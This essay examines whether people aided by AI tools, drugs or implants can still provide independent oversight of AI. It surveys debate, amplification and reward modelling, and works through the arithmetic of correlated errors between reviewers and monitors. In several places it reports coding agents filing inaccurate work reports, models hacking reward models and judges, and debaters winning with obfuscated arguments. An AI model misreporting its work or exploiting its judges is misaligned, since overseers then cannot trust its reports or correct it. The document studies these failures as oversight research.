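# Can people whose judgment is aided by AI, drugs or brain implants be trusted to oversee AI?

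## Principals, oversight and the kinds of human augmentation

Human oversight of AI means people check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. AI companies depend on it when they train and release their models, and the European Union's AI Act legally requires it for high-risk uses. Oversight works only if overseers bring some judgment of their own. Many now work with AI tools, sometimes with the system they are checking, and some proposals would go further and enhance overseers with drugs, brain implants or genetics so that they can keep up with AI. It is an open question whether people helped in these ways still provide a real check.

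A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself, editing files and running commands, and then reports what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to repair a database that kept failing because tables were missing. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its new code only after the developer objected. The code was discarding every block of database instructions because each block began with a comment.

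A busier reviewer might read only the report, find nothing odd in it and approve the repair. The same model wrote the code and the report, so if it misunderstood the missing tables, the mistake would affect both. The approval is formally the reviewer's, but it relies on the model's opinion that the repair works, because the reviewer has judged only a description of it.

The case is not isolated. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that an agent's final report refers to about one in eleven of its actions. Any summary leaves things out, but here the model under review selects what to omit. Serious mismatches seem much rarer. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull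 Requests*, found that 1.7% of the descriptions agents attach to code they submit for review seriously conflicted with the code.

### Principals and overseers

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts and whose judgment is the standard for its conduct. An AI can have several principals at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, names three types: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines principals more narrowly, as those with the authority to set or revise the system's goal, and calls those whose interests the system should serve beneficiaries. Under this definition, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a principal and its patients are beneficiaries.

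An *overseer* is a person who checks, rates, approves or corrects the AI's work. The developer with the broken database was both principal and overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as the normal position of someone using an agent, who wants the job done and also has to police how the agent does it. In larger organisations, different people hold the two roles. A paid rater, for example, applies guidelines that somebody else wrote, for the benefit of people neither of them will meet.

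Oversight requires more than a human presence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. They add that technology may support this work, so their definition can include the *aided overseer*, someone whose judgment forms with the help of AI tools, drugs, brain stimulation or an implant. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, add that an overseer must be prepared to monitor the process consciously and be in a position to intervene, which excludes much of what is called oversight. For example, someone who has to click "approve" before anything can happen, and always does, is part of the process but does not oversee it.

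### Where human verdicts enter

Human verdicts enter an AI system's life during training, before release and during use.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers, carry out safety evaluations and try to provoke bad behaviour. Raters' mistakes can carry over into the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that when people can no longer evaluate the work properly, their ratings can reward answers that merely look good.

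Before release, people read test results and decide whether to launch. At Anthropic, outside evaluators contribute to that decision, according to the same system card. AI is also used at this stage. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights Anthropic's earlier admission that, under time pressure, it used its model Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement.

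Once an AI system is in use, people oversee it mostly by approving its work. Li and colleagues note that Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents work through long chains of steps. It recommends that humans make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is, and includes AI-assisted oversight as one way to make them.

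Mitchell and colleagues describe how these approvals could affect later training. If a tired overseer approves quickly and the developer counts the approval as a success, further training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next quick approval more likely. They infer this risk from how companies train and evaluate models, and do not claim to have measured it.

An argument by Li and colleagues partly explains why the verdict should have to be human. Suppose two runs of a system leave the same internal record, but only one of them served the authorised goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Their example is an invented reference in a bibliography, which can look exactly like a real one until someone searches the literature. The developer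 who restarted the server was likewise looking for a fact outside the agent's account.

This shows that something must come from outside the record, but not that a person must supply it. A library database can settle whether a paper exists, and Li and colleagues are happy to automate checks of that kind once someone has validated them. They argue instead that people are needed because, if a system is meant to serve human purposes, it is up to people or their institutions to decide what those purposes are and when to revise them. I accept this, though it leaves open how much help those people may have.

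*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that high-risk systems be overseen by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Competence, independence and value-faithfulness

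Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. An aid can affect any of these. Distinguishing three properties helps show how it affects the overseer's verdict.

*Competence* is how often the overseer's verdicts are right, where there is a right answer.

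*Independence* is the degree to which the overseer's errors do not follow the errors or biases of the AI being checked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats it as a property of the reviewer and the model together, so the same reviewer may be independent of one model and not of another. A person who reads the model's output before forming a view is already less independent. Baum and Laux propose asking whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by other means. A radiologist who looks at the mammogram as well as the AI's flags could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. Their most difficult example is a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger follows the way the system assesses risk,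 even when the clinician overrules it.

Taken literally, the test also applies to a pathologist who depends on a microscope, but that dependence is acceptable because the microscope did not make the diagnosis under review. Dependence on an instrument becomes a problem for oversight when the instrument is the system being checked, or tends to fail in the same cases as that system.

*Value-faithfulness* is the degree to which the overseer's verdicts express values that the overseer, or the people they represent, would endorse, rather than values introduced by the aid. It needs a separate term because many verdicts, such as how blunt an assistant should be with someone who is grieving, can't be checked against a correct answer. The natural standard for comparison is the *unaided reference point*, the judgment the person would reach without help. This standard is imperfect because the unaided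 person may be tired or badly informed, and people usually want the aid to correct such problems.

An aid can raise one of these properties and lower another. Some invented examples:

- A reviewer checks medical summaries with a fact-checker built on the model that wrote them. She catches more wrong doses than she would alone. But if the model has a false belief about how two drugs interact, the writer and the checker share it, and she passes the error. Competence has gone up and independence down.
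- Her hospital switches to a checker from another company, trained on different data and less capable. Its mistakes no longer follow the writer's, though there are more of them. She is more independent and less often right.
- A rater uses an assistant that quotes the relevant guideline beside each answer. His verdicts move closer to what the authors of the guidelines wanted. If the assistant is also the model he is rating, its reading of the guidelines now affects both sides of the check, so value-faithfulness has come at the price of independence.
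- A content moderator takes a stimulant and still spots rule violations in the tenth hour. If the drug also makes him harsher on borderline posts, in a way he would disown the next morning, he has gained competence and lost value-faithfulness.

### Where the aids act

AI tools change the information an overseer receives. Some supply evidence, such as search results or extracts from a log. Others supply arguments, such as a critique of the answer under review, and others supply a verdict, such as a score, label or recommendation. The closer a tool's output is to a verdict, the less the overseer has to work out. The report in the database case looked like evidence but included the verdict that the fix had worked. People use these tools every day on a very large scale, especially in software. The tools are also the basis of *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that use AI to help people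 judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone.

Drugs and brain stimulation change the state of the person judging, chiefly their attention, wakefulness and motivation, rather than the material they judge. Doctors prescribe stimulants such as methylphenidate to millions of people with attention disorders, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Some healthy people take these drugs to study or work longer. Clinics treat depression with magnetic pulses through the skull, and anyone can buy a headset that passes a weak current through the scalp. There is no public sign that any AI developer uses these drugs or this equipment to improve its overseers.

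Some brain implants read the brain's signals and pass them to a *decoder*, software that turns them into words, movements or choices. The decoder is usually a trained model itself, so the verdict that comes out may depend on the model's estimate of what the person meant. Few people have these implants, and most of them are volunteers with paralysis in clinical trials. Implants that send signals into the brain are much more common. Surgeons have fitted well over a hundred thousand people with deep brain stimulators, mainly for Parkinson's disease. Both kinds are medical devices, and neither is an established way to improve a healthy person's judgment.

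Large increases in human intelligence are still only a proposal. Advocates have suggested embryo selection, gene editing and emulating whole brains in computers, hoping to produce people who could understand AI systems that nobody can follow today. A few companies already rank embryos by genetic scores for intelligence, but the expected gain is only a few IQ points, and a child born now will not be old enough to oversee AI for about two decades.

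The kinds of aid also differ in how easily one can remove them and compare a person's judgment with and without them. A reviewer can close an AI tool and judge the case again. A drug wears off. An implant can be switched off, though the brain may have adapted to it, and someone enhanced before birth has no unaided judgment to return to. The example of the intensive care clinician is a reason not to rely too heavily on this ordering, because the AI tool still affects the clinician's judgment when it is off.

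### Terms for reliance and its effects

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically. Awareness of the bias may not do much to remove it.

*Over-reliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is ignoring it when it is right. The same reviewer can do both. Both terms apply only when there is a right answer. *Deferral* is the neutral term for adopting the AI's choice whether or not a right answer exists, and experts do it too.

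*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to an outside tool. Writing a shopping list is a harmless example. A reviewer who reads an agent's report instead of tracing its actions has offloaded the work of reconstructing what happened, and doing that work might have exposed a mistake.

*Deskilling* is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for a while. Offloading does not always lead to deskilling, but when it does, switching the tool off does not restore the judgment the overseer would once have reached alone.

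## What proposals for overseeing stronger AI assume about the human judge

Every proposal for scalable oversight uses human judgment somewhere, because nothing else in the design determines what counts as a good answer. The proposals differ in where they use that judgment and what they require of it. Some rely on an unaided person at the start, but most need a person who stays reliable while AI is helping them, which is harder to get.

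### Learning from human ratings

The simplest design is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers already use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits it into two parts. A *reward model* learns to predict how the user would rate an output, and the developer then trains the agent to produce outputs that score highly. Users need to be able to recognise a good result, even if they don't know how to do the task themselves, so the design suits tasks where recognising a good result is easier than producing one. For example, a computer may need an extremely long time to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

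Each rating depends on human judgment. Random errors average out over many ratings, but errors in the same direction do not. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several sources of such errors, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

The user also has to keep rating the agent's behaviour during training. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. A user who is still giving ratings can mark down behaviour that exploits the reward model in this way when it appears, provided they recognise it as a trick.

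People can't be expected to do that when the output is raw machine code, or a new gene released into an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to show. Leike and colleagues accept that unaided people cannot train agents for such tasks in this way. The other proposals try to give people enough help to do it.

### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, passes those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The developer trains the model to predict what the person and the copies would answer together. The person then works with the improved model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version as repeatedly training a model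 to imitate a human who has access to that model.

At first X answers at random, so the first training target is effectively H working alone. After that, the target is H working with X's help.

Christiano and colleagues discuss choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A smaller, invented version shows how an error by H can pass from one round to the next. H starts with single streets. On one street, timetable P would save residents 100 hours a month at rush hour and 20 at night, while timetable Q would save 70 and 60. Q is better, by 130 hours to 120. But H works office hours and, without noticing, gives night-time hours half weight, which puts P ahead by 110 to 100. H chooses P and judges other streets the same way, and X learns to judge them that way too.

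In the next round, H has to choose a timetable for a district of ten streets. H asks X about each street, gets P for eight and Q for two, and so chooses P. H has made no new mistake, but X now learns the biased answer as the right one for districts. One round later, H compares plans for the whole city by asking X about districts, and nobody considers night buses any more.

A helper can do the same damage even when H is fair. Suppose X estimates night travel from ticket sales and so misses everyone with a monthly pass. H adds up the estimates correctly but gets a total that is too low. The next X learns to reproduce that total, and nothing in the training data marks it as the helper's mistake.

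Amplification can also correct mistakes. With a better X, H could return to the first street, ask who travels there at night and how missing a bus affects them, and realise that the original answer was unfair. But H has to think to ask these questions and then reject the bias once it is visible. If H sincerely believed that night workers mattered less, that belief could remain after every round.

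Ordinary errors can accumulate too. If a district answer depends on ten street answers, each right 99% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. If a city answer depends on a hundred street answers, all hundred will be right about 37% of the time. H can check an answer by asking the same question in different ways, but this helps only if the answers don't share a mistake.

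H's values enter mainly when H combines the answers. There is no outside measure of a good transport plan, so the standard depends on how H weighs cost, coverage and risk. Christiano and colleagues expect X eventually to help with this weighing too. To save H's time, they also train another model to predict H's decisions and use it to generate the training data. In their experiments, H was a program rather than a person. It broke up five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and was called between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task during training. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that people can break up real problems.

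If all went well, X would approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. Christiano calls the ideal version *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". H receives a question and can send subquestions to, say, ten copies of H, each of whom can do the same. Six levels down there are a million copies. HCH involves no AI, so of all these proposals it comes closest to defining good judgment by what unaided people would conclude. But each copy sees only a small part of the problem, and all of them share H's blind spots.

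### Recursive reward modelling

For harder tasks, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, which applies the same idea to ratings. The user trains a first agent by rating, without AI help, the work it produces. That agent then helps the user rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels could have helper agents summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar, and could then rate a novel without reading all of it.

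The helpers' tasks must be simpler than the task under review, and together they must cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies from other books, training may produce an agent that copies.

As the chain of agents grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more details to trusted agents. Leike and colleagues compare the case for trusting the whole chain to a proof by induction. In the first step, the unaided user trains an agent whose work a person can judge directly. The argument then holds only if a user helped by a well-behaved agent can always train another well-behaved agent. Leike and colleagues leave this open because they don't know whether one agent's small mistakes will grow in the next or whether training can dampen them.

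*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear-cut answer, and that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence. If five helpers report that a safety experiment succeeded but all rely on the same faulty measurement, a user who counts their reports as five independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

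### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the human a smaller job. Two AI debaters answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person picks as the winner the one who gave the most useful true information. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument, ideally the one that decides the matter, rather than everything that could be said about either place.

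Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honest arguments tend to win, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues regard this as something to test, but they use an example about counting prime numbers to explain why it might hold.

There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. She has to split her total, and says there are 15 below 50 and 11 above. The other debater, Bob, knows the first figure is right, so he challenges the second. They keep halving the range until Alice has to defend a single number, perhaps 91, as prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 times 13. The judge has done some addition and checked one number, and could do the same for a range far too long to count through.

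Irving and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge handles small checks reliably and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks proposed solutions without a debate can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

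So a judge who can't answer the original question only has to get the last small point right, after listening to two debaters who may be far more capable. Irving and colleagues think debate works once judges are good enough, but they don't know whether people are that good. One obstacle is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest that majority votes among several judges, better instructions and practice might help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that overseers may also assume from the start that the model is right, because they know it is very capable.

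The judge also has to be willing to check claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used AI judges and found that adding a critic improved verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised its objections instead of verifying them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge who only reports what each side said is unlikely to add much.

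Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates, so people might judge only a fraction of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) represents human judgment as an oracle that answers any small question put to it. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, and only the verifier's questions go to real raters. This saves human time, but it makes the raters' answers the standard, so a bias they all shared would count as correct.

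### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. In the prime-counting game, Bob could always tell which half contained the error. But AISI cites human experiments at OpenAI, reported by Barnes in 2020, where dishonest debaters could win with *obfuscated arguments*, whose flaws are too hard to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. He knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't tell which, and Alice may not know either. If he challenges one at random, he will probably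 pick a true one and lose, so the judge can assess that claim correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

The paper's proposed solution, *prover-estimator debate*, lets Bob express this kind of doubt by giving a probability for each claim instead of having to pick out the false one. He can give each of the hundred claims a 99% chance of being true and still maintain that one is false. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she can't tell the false claim from the true ones, she has little to gain from challenging him, because 99% is only one percentage point too low for nearly all the claims.

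The drawback is that an honest Alice can't win with such a fragile argument either. To win with a true answer, she needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly, and AISI warns that researchers may be unable to prove that their methods have this stability. AISI's agenda describes prover-estimator debate as untested. Guan and Hou later tested it with language models in *When Debate Fails* and found misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to fit the theory.

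A sound debate would be only part of the case for trusting a model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on four claims: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. The judge's quality matters most for the second claim, because a model could become very good at winning over a gullible judge without being honest.

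### How far the designs depend on an unaided person

HCH depends on an unaided person throughout, because its answers are defined as what copies of that person would work out together. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling need an unaided person only at the start, for tasks simple enough to judge alone. After that, they need someone whose judgment stays reliable with help. In debate, the judge never gives an unaided verdict on the main question, and such a verdict would be of little use because debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone.

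Researchers still rely on unaided people to check whether a method has worked. In *sandwiching*, a type of experiment that Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts use a model to try to answer questions that are too hard for them alone, and researchers see how close they come to the judgment of unaided experts. The test therefore works only where experts can answer without the model, and it becomes harder to run as experts adopt the same tools.

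Deskilling would therefore harm some of these designs more than others. Someone who had lost the ability to do a task alone might still judge a debate about it well, but would be a poor starting point for amplification and a poor benchmark for sandwiching.

### Judge hacking

*Judge hacking* occurs when a system trained to win a judge's approval learns to exploit the judge's biases and blind spots. Amplification by imitation is less exposed to this because it trains the system to match the answer that the human and their helpers would give.

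In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, with another language model as judge, and observed judge hacking. When a model trained without an opponent, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. With a critic added, accuracy peaked higher and then held steady. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers.

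But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's flaws. Its output included bold type, capitals and insistent claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its visible output because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. They suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will lead a model to exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the process prevents it.

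Their judge was a model, but training could exploit people's weaknesses too. In the AISI paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that alignment is largely a human problem because it relies on human judgments throughout. They identify five bottlenecks. People's judgments are biased and depend on context, their values differ and conflict, and their attention is limited. People also struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise and to verify work beyond their expertise.

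Cognitive scientists have studied many of the biases involved. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, and that people often stop searching once they find something acceptable. A model could learn to exploit either tendency without anyone intending it. For example, if raters rarely read past the first few pages, reports with their weakest claims on page forty will score better, and training will produce more of them.

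Giving a human rater an aid changes which weaknesses a model can exploit. A fact-checking tool might catch a false claim on page forty of a long document, but a model trained on the ratings of someone using that tool can also learn which errors the tool misses.

### Why keep people involved at all

Human judges are slow as well as fallible. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far more than a person can review quickly. They expect current AI systems to provide the training rewards for the next generation. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

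Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, want people to stay more directly involved in reaching verdicts, for two reasons. People and AI systems have different strengths, so a good combination should judge better than either alone. Human values also keep changing, so AI systems will continue to need human input about them. Sophie Bridgers, a co-author, has defended a stronger version of the second reason, that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. She accepts that people can misjudge their own values, especially when rushed. But she argues that if nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions, it doesn't accord with human values.

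Her position allows a lot of AI help. In her example, a carefully chosen group answers and discusses a series of questions, and an AI turns the answers into a draft constitution for itself. The group criticises the draft, and the AI points out where the criticisms contradict the earlier answers.

One critic replied online that a committee reviewing such a draft is a physical system, so an AI good at prediction could work out what the committee would conclude. The critic argued that if the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't have to meet, and that this might be safer because a real committee is more exposed to manipulation than a prediction within the AI's own decision-making. The critic also objected that people's conclusions shift with what they have read and how someone frames the question, and preferred to look for an account of human values that is robust to such inconsistency.

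The proposals already do some of this, since amplification can use a model that predicts H and debate can use one that predicts the judge. But someone has to check whether the predictions are accurate, which Irving and colleagues would do by showing the same debate to the predictor and to a human. Checking against real people matters most for new kinds of question, where past verdicts are the weakest guide.

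A prediction also lacks the committee's authority. An accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election, because voters make a decision as well as reveal their preferences. If Li and colleagues are right that people or their institutions must set an AI system's purposes, predicting their decision isn't enough. It's also unclear which committee the AI should predict, since the same people might decide differently if an AI advised them.

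## How much a human check adds when its errors follow the machine's

All of these designs can tolerate a judge who sometimes makes mistakes, but they work much less well when the judge makes the same mistakes as the AI. Simple probability shows how large the difference is.

Suppose an automated monitor misses a fraction m1 of an AI system's errors, and a person who reviews the same work without seeing the monitor's output misses a fraction m2. An error gets through only if both miss it, which happens with probability

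m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the chance that both miss an error if their misses are unrelated. The second is positive if errors that fool the monitor tend to fool the person too, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of errors and the person misses 30%. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), the person catches seven of every ten errors that the monitor misses, and 3% of all errors get past both. At r = 0.2, 5.7% get past both, and at r = 0.5, 9.9% do, so the person adds almost nothing. With these miss rates, r can't rise above about 0.51, because the two can't both miss more errors than the monitor misses alone. The person still catches 70% of all errors, so a test of the person's competence would not reveal the problem.

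In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied a formula of this kind to breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on X-rays for a human reader. They pointed out that software that is especially good at finding the cancers readers overlook could be very useful even if it did much worse on most other cancers.

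### Why separate checks fail together

Even when two checkers are kept apart, r stays above zero, because some cases are harder for everyone. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for critical software written in several versions by separate teams. Suppose half of an AI's errors are easy to spot and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. Even if they never speak to each other, 13% of the errors will get past both, more than the 9% that multiplying 30% by 30% would give.

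In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Littlewood and colleagues report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But groups of three that decided by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. A second check can therefore be well worth having even if it isn't independent, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

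### When the reviewer sees the assistant's verdict

An aided overseer usually sees the assistant's verdict before deciding, so the assistant's mistakes can cause the person's. Strigini and colleagues therefore use two miss rates for the person, one for cases where the assistant succeeds and one for cases where it fails.

In an illustrative example, an AI makes 100 errors and an unaided reviewer misses 40 of them. With an assistant, the reviewer misses 5% of the errors the assistant flags and 80% of those it endorses as correct. If the assistant endorses a share s of the errors, the aided reviewer misses 5 + 75s of them.

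| Share of errors the assistant endorses (s) | Missed by the aided reviewer | Missed by the unaided reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.47 | about 40 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 57.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 |

The assistant helps only while s is below about 0.47, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether s is that low. If the 100 errors were scattered among 1,000 answers, an assistant that endorsed all 900 correct answers and 70 of the wrong ones would be 93% accurate. The reviewer would still do better without it.

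At s = 1, the AI errs only where the assistant agrees with it. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a developer runs the assistant first and has the AI fix everything it flags. If the assistant endorsed 20 of the original 100 errors, only those 20 remain, and a reviewer using the same assistant misses 16 of them. A reviewer without it, still missing 40%, would miss 8. Using the assistant to remove 80 errors helped a lot, but showing its verdicts to the reviewer afterwards does harm. Training a model on an aided reviewer's ratings could raise s in a similar way.

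The break-even point also depends on how many more errors the reviewer misses when the assistant endorses them. If the reviewer missed 50% of endorsed errors instead of 80%, the assistant would help until s reached 0.78. If endorsements had no effect and the reviewer missed the usual 40%, the assistant would help at any s below 1.

A better assistant may not help much if it improves on the wrong cases. Strigini and colleagues used invented but realistic numbers in a breast-screening example. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers, which were the most common, lowered the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers caught nearly as many of those cancers when the software failed. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered the rate to 17.1%.

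### How often models share mistakes

In practice, s depends on how similar the assistant's errors are to those of the model under review. Raw agreement measures this poorly because accurate models agree most of the time by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%.

A measure called error consistency subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

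(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For models of equal accuracy, this equals r in the formula for joint misses. These two models are wrong together on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure in two ways. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model assigns to each option, so a 51% to 49% split isn't treated as certainty. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

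They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the accuracy problem by using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Random choice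 is a weak baseline, though, because a good exam question includes a wrong option that tempts anyone who half understands it.

The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases are both wrong in nearly 5%, so each shares about 60% of the other's mistakes. If the same held when one model checked another's work, s would be about 0.6, which is past the break-even point in the example above.

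Choosing a very different model lowers the correlation but can mean choosing a less accurate one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and five small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By the same arithmetic, one of them would still endorse about 45% of a leading model's errors and reject about a third of its good answers.

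Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. If 4% of the key were wrong and two judges each made unrelated mistakes on another 4% of cases, their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. When Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the key, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels have little effect. The correlation of 0.56 among the leading models is therefore less certain than it looks.

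### Panels and groups of reviewers

Adding more judges helps only to a limited extent when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. This number can't exceed 1/r, however many judges are added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people was taken as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli estimates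 that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes, though measuring people against their own majority favours them.

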